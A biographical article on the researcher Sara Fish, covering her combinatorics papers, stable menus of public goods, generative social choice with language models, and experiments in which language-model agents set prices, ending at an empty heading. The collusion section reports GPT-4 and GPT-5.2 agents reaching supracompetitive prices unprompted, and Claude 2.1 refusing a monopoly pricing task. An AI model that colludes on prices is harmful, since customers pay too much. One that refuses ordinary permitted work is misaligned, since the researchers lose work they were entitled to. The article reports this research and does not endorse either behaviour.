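# Sara Fish: Education, Research and Collaborators

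## Education, doctoral work and early mathematics

Sara Fish is a doctoral researcher at Harvard University who works across economics and computer science. Fish's most widely read work comes from two joint projects, a 2023 project on summarising public opinion with language models and a set of experiments in which language models set prices. Fish worked in pure mathematics before these projects and has continued to publish economic theory alongside them.

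Economics and computation, or EconCS, uses the tools of computer science to study markets, voting and incentives, and also applies economic theory to computing problems. It overlaps with social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. Election rules are the standard example. Much of Fish's recent work brings large language models (LLMs) into this field. These are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and can read instructions and write responses. A model's prompt is the written instructions and information it receives. An LLM agent is a language model that receives a goal and takes repeated actions towards it, such as setting a price each period.

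### Degrees, fellowships and teaching

According to Fish's home page, Fish has a B.S. in mathematics from Caltech and is a fourth-year PhD student at Harvard. The page already includes a 2026 journal article, so the doctorate probably began in 2022. Fish's adviser is Yannai Gonczarowski, who belongs to both the economics and the computer science departments. Gonczarowski co-wrote Fish's papers on pricing and on testing AI agents, but not the two on summarising opinion.

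The Kempner Institute, a Harvard centre for research on natural and artificial intelligence, lists Fish as a Ph.D. candidate in Applied Mathematics. Fish's papers list the affiliation as Harvard's School of Engineering and Applied Sciences, most recently in June 2026.

Two fellowships have supported Fish's doctorate. One is a Graduate Research Fellowship from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for three years of graduate study (Caltech, 2026). The other is from Harvard's Kempner Institute. *Kempner Institute announces recipients of 2024 Graduate Fellowships* (2024) lists Fish among 15 new fellows, who get mentorship, access to the institute's computing resources and funding up to the end of their fourth year.

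At Harvard, Fish was a teaching fellow for "Incentives in the Wild", a course cross-listed in computer science and economics, in autumn 2023 and spring 2025. Fish's earlier teaching at Caltech covered discrete mathematics and real analysis in 2019 and an introduction to proofs in summer 2021. Fish began organising the EconCS Seminar with Hossain in September 2024.

### Early work in combinatorics

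Fish's first three papers are in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging finite collections. All three follow the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős in studying how often distances repeat within a set of points. *Crescent Configurations in Normed Spaces* deals with point sets in which one distance occurs exactly once, another exactly twice, and so on. Fish wrote it with D. King, S. J. Miller, E. A. Palsson and C. Wahlenmayer. The other two papers concern what mathematicians call local properties. Fish wrote one with Ben Lund and Adam Sheffer, and the other with Cosmin Pohoata and Sheffer.

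They involve counting the distinct differences between numbers in a set, always subtracting the smaller number from the larger. The six pairs in {1, 2, 3, 4} give only three distinct differences, 1, 2 and 3, while the six pairs in {1, 2, 5, 7} give six, from 1 to 6. Differences repeat often when numbers are evenly spaced, but they need not when the spacing is irregular. The problem is to find the fewest distinct differences a large set can have if every small group of numbers within it has many.

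In *A Construction for Difference Sets with Local Properties* (2018), Fish, Lund and Sheffer constructed sets that have few differences overall but many in every part. The construction starts with the number 1. Adding a copy moved along by a chosen shift gives two numbers, and adding copies of both moved along by a second shift gives four. The shifts are irrational, and whole-number multiples of them add up to zero only when all the multiples are zero. After two steps the set has four distinct positive differences: the two shifts, their sum and the gap between them.

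Each further step doubles the set but only triples the number of differences, because each shift can appear in a difference with a plus sign, with a minus sign or not at all. The paper's count includes zero and negative differences, so {1, 2, 5, 7} has 13 rather than six. Ten steps produce 1,024 numbers with 59,049 differences, whereas a set of that size with no repeated differences would have more than a million. A set of n numbers built this way has n^(log₂ 3) differences, or about n^1.585, compared with a maximum close to n².

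The harder part was to show that no small piece of the set is too regular. Fish and colleagues proved that, for every k, any k numbers in the set have at least k^(log₂ 3) differences. Any four must therefore have at least nine. Four evenly spaced numbers have only seven, so the set contains no four evenly spaced numbers. The proof uses induction, splitting each piece in two along the last shift. One step relies on the program Mathematica to find the zeros of a function, and they added an argument to rule out any zeros the program might have missed.

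Points on a line are also points in the plane, so the construction gave the first non-trivial upper bound for Erdős's problem of distinct distances with local properties. It came out of a 2018 summer programme at the City University of New York, with support from Caltech's undergraduate research scheme. The paper with Pohoata and Sheffer gives lower bounds. One of its results, as Fish and colleagues restate it, is that if every k numbers in a set of n numbers have at least k²/2 + 2 differences, the whole set must have at least on the order of n^(2 − 8/k) differences, which comes close to the maximum as k grows. *Exponents in the local properties problem for difference sets have a gap* (2025), a later study of the same problem, cites both papers.

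### Stable menus of public goods

At Harvard, Fish joined a project that Gonczarowski had begun with Sergiu Hart of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Fish, Gonczarowski and Hart (2024) begin *Stable Menus of Public Goods* with the problem of which courses an online university should offer. Such a course is a public good in the sense that any number of students can take it. But a course with too few students does not cover its cost, and students will object if the university leaves out a course that many of them want. Cash machines in a city and trails for a hiking club raise the same problem. The paper is pure economic theory. It appeared in February 2024, while the language-model projects were under way, and later at EC 2025, a conference on economics and computation.

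In the model, each person ranks the goods and uses whichever good on the menu they like best. There are no payments, and the number of goods on the menu is not fixed. A menu is (t, u)-stable if every good on it has at least t users and, for each good off the menu, fewer than u people prefer it to everything on the menu. Adding goods to a menu helps meet the second condition but can leave some goods with too few users to meet the first.

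A small example shows how they can conflict. Nine students choose among courses A, B and C. Three rank them A, B, C; three rank them B, C, A; and three rank them C, A, B. By symmetry, the other menus of one or two courses behave like the ones below.

| Menu | Users of each course | Largest group wanting a missing course |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 9 |
| A | A: 9 | 6 (for C) |
| A and B | A: 6, B: 3 | 3 (for C) |
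| A, B and C | 3 each | None |

Suppose each course needs four users. If seven students are needed to add a course to the menu, offering only A is stable, because only six prefer C. If six are enough, no menu is stable, because six students will prefer the same other course to any course offered alone, and any longer menu includes a course with only three users. The same circular preferences cause the Condorcet paradox in voting, where a majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C and a third prefers C to A.

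How much larger than t u must be to guarantee a stable menu depends on the number of goods, g. For two goods, it is enough for u to be at least t. For three to six goods, Fish and colleagues found that a stable menu is guaranteed exactly when u is at least 2t − 1. They did not expect the rule to be so simple, or to fail at seven goods. With t = 12 and u = 23, for example, any six courses have a stable menu whatever the students want, but with seven courses there is a group of 70 students for which no menu is stable.

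The proofs for three and four goods are ordinary mathematics. A simple procedure adds any good that u or more people demand and removes any good with fewer than t users. If the procedure stops, it has found a stable menu. With four goods, the procedure can cycle without stopping, but then the cycle can be used to find a stable menu.

For five and six goods, the proof needs a computer. Fish and colleagues represent a population by the number of people who hold each possible ranking, which makes it a point in a space with one dimension per ranking. Each menu corresponds to a region of that space, made up of the populations for which the menu is stable. If the regions together cover every point, a stable menu always exists. The published code, which anyone can rerun, checks for uncovered points and finds none. It uses z3, a program that determines whether a list of logical and arithmetical conditions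 can all hold at once. The code also includes a second method, integer programming, which was much slower.

For seven goods, the same program found a counterexample with 144 people, which the authors simplified by hand into the symmetrical group of 70. They could not extend the method much further because the number of possible rankings, counting incomplete ones, rises from 1,957 for six goods to 13,700 for seven. A month of computing did not settle whether a stronger counterexample exists.

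That left a wide gap for larger menus. A stable menu may fail to exist when the ratio (u − 1)/(t − 1) is below about 2.09, and one always exists when the ratio is at least g − 2 and everyone ranks all the goods. For 600 electives and a minimum of 11 students per course, the guarantee holds only if it takes at least 5,981 students to force a change, which the authors concede is of little practical use. If the electives fall into 100 departments of six and students mostly want courses in their own department, that number drops to 21.

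The paper's impossibility result concerns strategyproof methods of choosing menus, in which nobody can get a better outcome by misreporting their preferences. With two goods, one such method offers both if both would have enough users and otherwise takes a majority vote, or offers nothing if there are fewer than t people in all. With three to six goods, no method that always picks a stable menu and treats everyone alike is strategyproof. The proof considers exactly 2t − 1 people. Each good needs at least t users, so every stable menu has a single good, and choosing the menu amounts to holding an election. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, any voting rule for three or more candidates that respects unanimity and has no dictator can be manipulated. Because the proof depends on the case of 2t − 1 people, Fish and colleagues leave open whether strategyproof methods exist under narrower conditions.

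### Later theory and a return to the menus

Fish, together with Gonczarowski and Salil Vadhan, also advised Jason Tang on theoretical work. *Tradeoffs in Privacy, Welfare, and Fairness for Facility Location* (Fish, Gonczarowski and colleagues, 2026) builds on Tang's undergraduate thesis. The problem is where to put a public facility along a line when people's locations must stay private. The privacy standard is differential privacy, which requires that changing one person's data barely alter the probability of any outcome. A rule that meets this standard has to add some randomness, so the facility will usually miss the best spot, the median person's location.

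The paper's new question is who bears that loss. If people are split almost evenly between the two ends of the line, one person's move can shift the median from one end to the other, but a private rule cannot respond that sharply to one person. Any such rule therefore has some arrangement in which a person may end up at least half the line's length farther from the facility. At usual levels of privacy, the chance of this is above a quarter. When people cluster around the middle, however, the paper gives a rule that is optimal or nearly so for both the total loss and the largest individual loss.

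Two months later, Fish returned to the open gap in the menu problem. In *Stable Menus of Public Goods*, a sole-authored follow-up with the same main title, Fish (2026) asked GPT-5.5 Pro to improve on the published bounds. Half of the prompts contained only a link to the original paper and a brief request, while the others added Fish's hints about promising directions. All ten attempts to improve the lower bound of 2.09 succeeded, and the hints saved time without improving the results. A longer set-up, in which a second model repeatedly prompted the first to continue, raised the bound to about 2.67.

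The upper bound was harder to improve. All ten attempts technically did so, but eight of the improvements were close to trivial. Four of those eight showed that the g − 2 guarantee also covers people who rank only some of the goods, an easy step that the three human authors had overlooked. The one substantial improvement came from a prompt with hints and used a technique absent from the original paper. It replaced g − 2 with roughly g/2 + log₂(g + 1), which is a better guarantee when there are about twelve or more goods. For 600 electives, the required ratio falls from 598 to about 309. Fish suggests that hints may make the model more ambitious, but one success in five attempts is weak evidence for that.

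Fish then compared the model with Fish's own performance as a first-year PhD student. Gonczarowski and Hart had written an unpublished manuscript before Fish joined them, so the model could start from the same point. Fish, who was both the only student in the comparison and its judge, found the model slightly less effective but called the student's advantage "fragile".

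## Generative social choice, a method for summarising public opinion

On online platforms such as Polis, which Taiwan has used in national policymaking, people submit statements on an issue and vote on one another's. The platform then highlights a few statements as representative. It can choose only from what participants wrote, so it may miss a statement that a third of them would have agreed on. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2024) treat every possible statement as a candidate and use a language model to search for good ones. The result is a slate, a short list of statements chosen to represent the group's opinions.

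### The team and the OpenAI grant

Ariel Procaccia, a professor of computer science at Harvard, and Manuel Wüthrich, then a postdoctoral researcher there, had already worked on choosing statements for platforms like Polis. They were among the first to connect this task to social choice theory, Paul Gölz says in OpenAI's *Democratic Inputs to AI* (2023), a recording of talks at the company by the team and other recipients of its grants. Gölz was also a Harvard postdoc and later moved to Cornell. Gili Rusak and Itai Shapira were doctoral students, like Fish. David Parkes, a computer scientist at Harvard's engineering school, also co-wrote the 2024 study of the Habermas machine, an AI system that drafts statements a whole group can accept. The seven authors are listed alphabetically, so Fish's name coming first does not mean that Fish did the most work.

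OpenAI paid for part of the project through "Democratic Inputs to AI", a programme it announced in May 2023 to fund experiments in letting the public help decide the rules for AI systems. Nearly 1,000 teams applied and ten received $100,000 each, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). The teams presented their prototypes to one another and to OpenAI staff at a demo day in September 2023. The Harvard team had just released its paper as a preprint. The paper appeared at the EC conference in July 2024 and in the *Journal of the ACM* in 2026.

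### Two kinds of question for a language model

Proving anything about a language model is hard, so the team split the problem into two steps. They first assumed that the model answers certain questions perfectly and proved that a procedure built on those answers yields a fair slate. They then measured how well a real model answers those questions.

The procedure needs two kinds of query. A discriminative query asks how a particular participant would rate a particular statement. A generative query takes a group of participants and a number r, and asks for the statement whose r-th highest rating within the group is as high as possible. With r = 20, for example, the query compares statements by their twentieth-highest rating in the group.

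The standard of fairness is balanced justified representation (BJR). A slate of k statements representing n people satisfies BJR if the people can be assigned to the statements, about n/k to each, so that no group of at least n/k people is neglected. A group is neglected if there is a statement that all its members would rate at or above some level, while they all rate their assigned statements below that level.

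Process 1, the team's basic procedure, builds the slate one statement at a time. For example, suppose six residents disagree about cars in their city centre and want a slate of two statements, so any three of them deserve one. For simplicity, there are only three possible statements, which the residents would rate from 0 to 6 as follows.

| Resident | Ban cars | Ban cars at weekends | No ban |
|---|---|---|---|
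| Ana | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Ben | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Cara | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Dev | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Eva | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Finn | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The first generative query covers all six people, with r = 3. The third-highest rating is 5 for the full ban, 3 for the weekend ban and 2 for no ban, so the procedure adds the full ban to the slate and assigns it to the three people who rated it highest, Ana, Ben and Cara. The second query covers the remaining three, Dev, Eva and Finn. Their lowest ratings are 0 for the full ban, 3 for the weekend ban and 2 for no ban, so the procedure adds the weekend ban, which completes the slate.

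Eva and Finn would much prefer no ban, but BJR guarantees nothing to a group of two. More than one slate can satisfy BJR. A full ban paired with no ban would also do so, and would have a higher total rating, although Dev would be left with a statement rated 2. A weekend ban paired with no ban would fail, because Ana, Ben and Cara all rate the full ban at least 5 and both of those statements at most 4.

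If every query is answered perfectly, Process 1 always satisfies BJR, and it needs only one generative query per statement. Suppose a group is large enough to deserve a statement, and all its members would rate some statement at 5 or more. The whole group is still present at the start of the first round in which the procedure sets any of them aside, so the query could return that statement. The statement it does return must therefore have an r-th highest rating of at least 5. Since the procedure sets aside the r people who rate the chosen statement highest, any group member set aside in that round must rate it at 5 or more. The group is therefore not neglected, and the same argument works for any other rating level.

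A stricter definition would count a group as neglected whenever all its members preferred some other statement to their own, without requiring a shared rating level. Fish and colleagues show that this version is sometimes impossible to satisfy. Their counterexample uses circular preferences, like those of the students choosing courses in Fish's work on menus.

### When the model cannot read everyone's opinions

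A generative query must include enough text about each person for the model to infer their preferences. With thousands of participants, that text will not fit in a single prompt. The team therefore asked what happens if each query can cover only some of the participants.

In the worst case, no number of queries can guarantee BJR if each covers slightly fewer than n/k people. Larger queries may not help much. When each covers at most an eighth of the participants, any procedure that guarantees BJR needs at least (2/k)e^(n/(12k)) queries. For 12,000 people and a slate of ten statements, that is more than 10^42 queries, even though each could cover 1,500 people and a group of 1,200 is large enough to deserve a statement.

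The proof uses a case in which a few popular statements are hidden among a vast number of unpopular ones. Every small group has statements that its members love and nobody else likes. A query about part of the population can keep returning these statements, and a slate of them leaves most people unrepresented. The paper calls such cases contrived, since real opinions are unlikely to be so disconnected.

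They make this precise with the VC dimension, a measure of complexity from learning theory. Here it is the size of the largest group of people in which, for every possible subset, there is some statement that the members of that subset, and no one else in the group, rate above a given level. If people differ only along three scales (social, fiscal and religious) and prefer statements close to their own position, the VC dimension is four. Whenever it is finite, a modified procedure can run its generative queries on random samples of participants and still satisfy BJR with high probability.

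The sample size depends on the VC dimension and the length of the slate but not on the total number of participants, so in principle the method could serve a whole country. The samples would still be large, because their size grows with the fourth power of the slate's length, a factor of 625 for a slate of five. Fish and her collaborators ran their trials with 100 people, so they could include everyone and use Process 1.

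### Trials with survey participants

The first trial was about chatbot personalisation, the subject of the OpenAI pilot. In November 2023 the team surveyed 100 US residents and used GPT-4 to produce five statements, each with a rule for chatbots, a reason and an example. Another 100 people rated the statements, and the team assigned 20 of them to each statement to best fit their ratings. All but seven felt well represented by their assigned statement. Four of those seven did not trust chatbot companies to respect privacy choices or keep data safe.

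Later versions of the paper replace this pilot with a survey about abortion and use GPT-4o, a newer model. A hundred US residents described their views at length and rated five example statements on how well each captured their view, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"). To test discriminative queries, the team gave the model a person's written answers and four of their ratings and had it predict the fifth. Its predictions were off by 0.93 points on average.

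Process 1 depends more on the order of the ratings than on their exact values. Among pairs of ratings whose true values differed, the model ordered 86.7% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. When both ratings were of the same statement, it still ordered 83.3% of pairs correctly, so its predictions reflected differences between people and not only the popularity of statements.

Generative queries were harder because GPT-4o could write a good statement for a group of like-minded people but was poor at finding such a group. The team used conventional clustering software to find the groups, based on the model's estimates of how far each person agreed with 50 points drawn from the survey answers. The model then wrote statements for several groups, and the team used discriminative queries to pick the best statement. Nobody can check how close the result comes to a perfect generative query,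 because that would mean searching every possible statement.

The final slate had three statements supporting abortion rights, one opposing abortion and one in between. Of 100 new participants, 84 said that their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well". As in the first pilot, the team assigned people to statements after seeing their ratings, which raises the scores of any slate that covers the main positions. A comparison slate also did well. For that slate, 78 people chose one of the top two ratings, and the mean rating was 5.15, compared with 5.31 for the team's own.

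The two slates differed more clearly when the researchers looked for neglected groups, meaning people who shared a complaint that a statement from the other slate could answer. The largest such group had five members for the team's slate and nine for the comparison slate, while a group of 20 would have broken BJR. This check covered only the ten statements that people had rated, so it cannot establish that the team's slate satisfied BJR. For high-stakes uses, the researchers suggest that participants also vote on one another's statements, and that organisers adopt the slate only if none of those statements reveals a neglected group.

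### Imperfect answers and a word budget

The proofs assume perfect answers, but a real model misses by almost a point on average. Fish and Procaccia studied this problem with Niclas Boehmer of the Hasso Plattner Institute in Germany. Their 2025 sequel, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, works out how much fairness remains when the model makes mistakes. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, selected it for a talk in July 2025, and the code is on Fish's GitHub account.

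The sequel also replaces the fixed number of statements with a limit on the total number of words. Each group gets a share of the words proportional to its size. If nine people in ten hold one view and the tenth holds the opposite, the majority view gets nine-tenths of the text. A slate with one equally long statement for each side would misrepresent the group's opinions.

The new guarantee allows for four kinds of error. Predicted ratings may be off by up to β levels. A generated statement may fall δ levels short of the requested rating, attract only a fraction γ of the support that the best statement would, and use only a fraction μ of the words allowed. With all four errors present, a group can claim to be neglected only if it is 1/(γμ) times the usual size and another statement would improve on its members' assigned ones by more than 2β + δ levels. If β and δ are both 1 and γ and μ are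 both 0.8, the group must be about 1.56 times the usual size and the improvement must exceed three levels.

On a six-level scale, that is a weak guarantee. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no procedure can improve the ratings part and that the group-size part is close to the best possible. In simulations with random errors, the slates were much fairer than the guarantee requires. Applying the theorem to a real model is still difficult because β is the model's largest error, and the abortion survey measured its average error.

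The working system is PROSE (Proportional Slate Engine). It needs only some text from each person and a word limit, whereas the original set-up needed a detailed survey with example ratings. The authors tested it on four datasets. Three contain drug reviews by 80 patients each, two on birth control and one on an obesity treatment. The fourth contains comments by 41 people on how to improve Bowling Green, Kentucky, from a consultation on Polis. The slates could be about 160 words long, or about two words per patient and four per Bowling Green resident.

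Two of the four baselines used a single prompt to get a proportional slate from GPT-4o, one with people's comments and one with only the topic. The third grouped similar comments and wrote a statement for each group. The fourth was a version of PROSE that chose five statements of any length, as in the original method. The table gives the average rating, on a scale of 1 to 6, of the statement assigned to each person.

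| Method | Birth control, all ratings | Birth control, extreme and middle ratings | Obesity | Bowling Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 3.42 | 3.87 | 3.39 | 3.54 |
| Five statements of any length | 3.05 | 3.11 | 3.20 | 2.76 |
| Grouping similar comments | 3.14 | 3.28 | 3.02 | 2.79 |
| Single prompt with comments | 2.76 | 3.10 | 2.75 | 3.06 |
| Single prompt, topic only | 2.58 | 2.77 | 3.15 | 2.54 |

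PROSE came first on every dataset, even against five-statement slates two to three times as long. When each slate was tested against 100 alternative statements, between 5% and 19% of the alternatives revealed a group that PROSE had neglected, compared with 13% to 68% for the baselines. On the obesity reviews, however, PROSE's advantage over the five-statement version and the topic-only prompt was not statistically significant.

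No person rated these slates. GPT-4o wrote the statements and also scored the slates. The authors used a different, more expensive prompt for scoring, and report that its ratings correlated only weakly with those PROSE used internally. They take this as a sign that the test was independent. But both sets of ratings are meant to predict the same people's preferences, so the weak correlation also suggests that at least one set is not very accurate. The abortion survey is better evidence that people recognise their own views in a slate.

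### Criticism and follow-up work

Some critics object to the OpenAI programme more than to the mathematics. Moats and Ganguly (2024), in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, studied all ten projects and approached every team. Six teams, including the Harvard group, replied by interview or email. Moats and Ganguly found that most of the projects shared six assumptions: that participation must work at large scale, concern a single general-purpose model, follow one format, produce abstract principles, reach consensus and involve a representative sample.

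Several of these criticisms apply to the Harvard pilot, which surveyed a representative sample online and asked for rules that chatbots should follow. The criticism about consensus applies less, because a slate can contain statements that contradict each other. OpenAI described the team's method as showing a range of opinions while finding some common ground.

Moats and Ganguly also argue that this kind of exercise can miss concerns the organisers did not expect. They held a small discussion with teachers in India, who tried using ChatGPT to write quizzes. The researchers had expected complaints about cultural stereotypes, but one teacher worried that students across the country would learn to predict the questions. A slate can represent only answers to the survey's questions, and BJR does not protect groups too small to deserve a statement.

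OpenAI was also under no obligation to act on the results. In January 2024 it said it would form a team to build public input into its models, but many grant recipients told Moats and Ganguly that the company had not seemed very interested in their findings.

A more recent critic, Flechtner (2026), doubts that language models can predict people's preferences well enough on contested subjects. *The Deliberative Deficit* analysed 1,980 runs in which groups of five AI agents answered questions from citizens' assemblies, in most runs both before and after a discussion. The groups started with about a third of the diversity of opinion found among human participants, and discussion did little to make their reasoning more consistent. Flechtner concludes that the ability to predict preferences, which generative social choice relies on, is probably weak where it matters most.

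These experiments bear only indirectly on Fish's work. The agents in the main study gave their own opinions, whereas a discriminative query predicts the rating of a real person who has already explained their views. The abortion survey tested such predictions directly on a contested subject, and they were fairly good. But it covered only one subject, and participants had supplied far more information than a typical online comment contains.

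Other researchers have since adapted the method. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, including Procaccia (2026), look for a single statement that a divided group can accept. Under their rule, 30% of participants can block a statement if they all prefer the same 70% or more of the alternatives to it. Their generative query draws a random statement from a fixed source, such as a language model with a set prompt. This is much easier to carry out than the original query, which requires the best possible statement. In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Blair and Larson (2026) also aim for a single statement, but apply fairness rules while the model is writing it.

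BJR can also be used without generated text. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) uses it to choose among opinions that participants have already submitted. Because a slate can satisfy BJR and still contain near-duplicates, the study adds a version that also rewards variety. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies similar ideas to the answers a model gives its users. It describes Fish and colleagues' method as another way to make those answers representative, but one that does not scale well enough to run each time someone asks a question.

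## Experiments on price collusion by language models

Firms increasingly let software set their prices, and competition authorities worry that it could learn to keep prices high without being told to. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer, an economist at Penn State, tested whether language models do this. The project began after a 2023 market design meeting of the National Bureau of Economic Research, a US research organisation. Its funders included AI companies. The first version of the paper appeared in March 2024 and the latest in March 2026.

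### The earlier result with Q-learning

A supracompetitive price is above the level that competing firms would reach in a one-shot game, where each sets its price once. Autonomous algorithmic collusion means that pricing algorithms arrive at supracompetitive prices without being told to. Emilio Calvano and three coauthors published the best-known evidence for it in 2020. They used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method in which a program keeps a table estimating the long-run profit from each price in each situation. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random, and after each period it updates the estimate for the price it charged.

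Two such programs learned to charge high prices. When one cut its price, the other responded with a price war, and then both returned to high prices. Schildknecht (2026), in *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion*, rewrote the code in another programming language and confirmed the result, with profit gains of 70–90%, where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit.

The programs took so long to learn that the danger of collusion seemed remote. Calvano and his coauthors considered learning complete only when each program's preferred price in every situation had stayed the same for 100,000 periods. For a firm that changed its price once a day, that would take 274 years. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that competitors might also exploit a program while it was still learning. Language models avoid much of this delay because, as Fish, Shorrer and Gonczarowski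 (2025) pointed out in a talk on the project, they need little or no training for a particular market.

### The market and the agents

The main experiment has two firms that sell similar products over 300 periods. Each unit costs 1 to make. If the firms charge p₁ and p₂, the first firm sells

q₁ = 100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

units per period. The 1 at the end represents customers who buy from neither firm. The table shows the profits that follow from this formula.

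| Prices | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 (competitive price) | 22.29 | 22.29 |
| Both charge 1.92 (monopoly price) | 33.75 | 33.75 |
| First charges 1.66, second charges 1.92 | About 41 | About 20 |

The monopoly price is what a single owner of both firms would charge. Both firms earn more at that price than at 1.47, but each can gain by undercutting the other. In a one-shot game, 1.47 is the only price at which neither firm can gain by changing its price alone. The researchers multiplied all money amounts by 3.2 or 10 in two-thirds of the runs, but the figures here are on the original scale.

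An LLM agent sets each firm's price. Its prompt gives the production cost, a price above which nobody would buy, and the last 100 periods of its own prices, sales and profits and its rival's prices. The prompt does not include the demand formula. Each period starts a new call to the model, so the agent writes notes on its plans and insights, which are included in the next prompt. The two agents can communicate only through their prices.

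Fish and colleagues first tested whether models could set prices for a monopolist, a simpler task. They ran five models three times each in December 2023 and January 2024. Only GPT-4 found the monopoly price, and it did so in all three runs, usually earning at least 99% of the maximum profit after the first 100 periods. Claude 2.1 refused to continue in two runs on the grounds that its pricing advice might exploit consumers. In a later test, GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all 12 runs when it kept its notes, but in only six of 12 when the researchers erased them after every period.

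### Two prompts and their prices

The main experiment compared two prompts, P1 and P2, with 21 runs of each. Both made long-run profit the top priority and asked the agent to explore many pricing strategies, and neither mentioned collusion. P1 added that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability". P2 allowed risky or aggressive experiments and included the hint that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

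Both prompts led to prices and profits above competitive levels. With P2, the average price over the last 50 periods was 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels. P1 produced substantially higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly level, and profits close to the maximum.

P2's hint gave the model no new information. When the researchers asked agents with each prompt whether undercutting a competitor typically increases sales, all 20 answers from each group were "Yes". The hint may have made the model focus more on undercutting, but the experiment cannot establish that.

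The main result also held when demand varied at random and when one firm had a better product. When an agent with P1 faced one with P2, both charged supracompetitive prices. The P2 agent charged less than its rival and earned more.

### Fear of price wars

High prices could last if each agent expected the other to punish a price cut. To look for this, Fish and colleagues estimated how an agent's price depended on both firms' prices in the previous period. The coefficient on the rival's price was 0.103 with P1 and 0.022 with P2, though the P2 figure was only weakly significant. If a rival cut its price by 10 cents, a P1 agent's next price would be about one cent lower on average. Price changes also lasted longer with P1, where the coefficient on an agent's own previous price was 0.484, compared with 0.280 for P2.

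The authors describe this pattern as consistent with rewards and punishments, but the punishments look too mild to deter a profitable price cut. If both firms charged 1.92 and one dropped permanently to 1.66, the P1 estimates imply that the other would come down only to about 1.87. The first firm would then earn about 39 per period, up from 33.75. The agents might react more sharply to a large cut than these averages suggest, since the estimates come from the last 200 periods of each run, after most of the early experimentation.

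The agents' written plans gave another clue, because many of them mentioned price wars. The researchers used a program to compare the meaning of the sentences that did so with statements in favour of starting or avoiding a price war, and most were closer to the statements in favour of avoiding one.

A model's writing does not always reflect what drives its choices, so the team also ran an "implantation" test. They added worries about price wars to the text that the agents worked from, and prices rose by 0.039. This is better evidence of cause and effect than the agents' written plans alone. But the increase is small compared with the 0.45 gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, and the team calls these worries only "a contributing factor".

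### Discounting and auctions

Economic theory predicts that collusion is harder when firms care less about the future, because the threat of later punishment matters less. At the suggestion of the economist Joe Harrington, the team changed P2 to say that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. Over 12 runs the average price was 1.685, almost the same as the 1.689 with the original P2. The plans became 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars, and 91 of the 94 sentences that mentioned them were about avoiding one. The team speculates that any mention of the future, even to play it down, made the model consider it more.

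The auction experiment had two bidders who placed the same value on an item. The higher bidder won and paid their own bid, so competition should have pushed bids up to the item's full value and left no profit. One prompt included the point that lower bids mean lower payments, and the other that higher bids win more often. Bidders earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value per auction with the first prompt and 0.6% with the second. Two bidders who always bid almost nothing would each average 50%, so even the first prompt led to profits far below those of perfect collusion.

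### A repeat with GPT-5.2

GPT-4 was old by the time of the latest revision, so in February 2026 the authors repeated the P1 experiment with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. They describe the average price and profit over 21 runs as both "about halfway" between the competitive and monopoly levels. The last column of the table gives the exact positions.

| Measure | Competitive level | GPT-5.2 | Monopoly level | Share of the way to monopoly |
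|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average price | 1.47 | 1.79 | 1.92 | 71% |
| Median price | 1.47 | 1.72 | 1.92 | 56% |
| Average profit | 22.29 | 27.19 | 33.75 | 43% |
| Median profit | 22.29 | 29.19 | 33.75 | 60% |

"About halfway" fairly describes the median price and the average profit, but it understates the average price. The average is above the median for price but below it for profit, which suggests that in a few runs prices were high enough to reduce profits. GPT-5.2 with P1 charged more than GPT-4 had with P2 but earned slightly less on average.

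The authors conclude that the newer model still shows autonomous algorithmic collusion. They did not repeat the experiment with P2, so they did not test whether the wording of the prompt still matters as much. In their later EconEvals project, they found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in Claude and Gemini models.

### Whether high prices amount to collusion

The paper defines collusion broadly enough to cover any supracompetitive price that algorithms reach without instructions to collude. Many economists use the word more narrowly, for high prices that firms sustain by threatening to punish anyone who undercuts.

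Some of the high prices in the experiments may not involve coordination. Prices above the monopoly level reduce both firms' profits, so they look more like mistakes than collusion. The 2024 version paired GPT-4 with a Q-learning program that had barely begun to learn and chose prices almost at random. GPT-4 still charged more than the competitive price, although its rival could neither cooperate nor punish. This is partly ordinary profit-seeking, because a firm whose rival charges 1.70 earns the most by charging about 1.57, which is above the competitive price.

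But high prices do not require threats, as Eshwar Ram Arunachaleswaran, Natalie Collina and colleagues proved in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* in 2024. In their model, one seller adopts a no-regret algorithm, which over time earns about as much as the best fixed price would have. A second seller then chooses a strategy to earn as much as possible against that algorithm. Prices end up near the monopoly level even if the second seller never reacts to the first. For example, it can set its prices at random, with probabilities that make a high price the first seller's best reply.

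The theorem supports choosing a broad definition, since customers pay too much whether or not the sellers threaten each other. It also means that regulation is harder, because a ban on algorithms that punish price cuts would not be enough. It does not explain GPT-4's behaviour, because nobody has shown that GPT-4 is a no-regret algorithm.

### Replications and more varied markets

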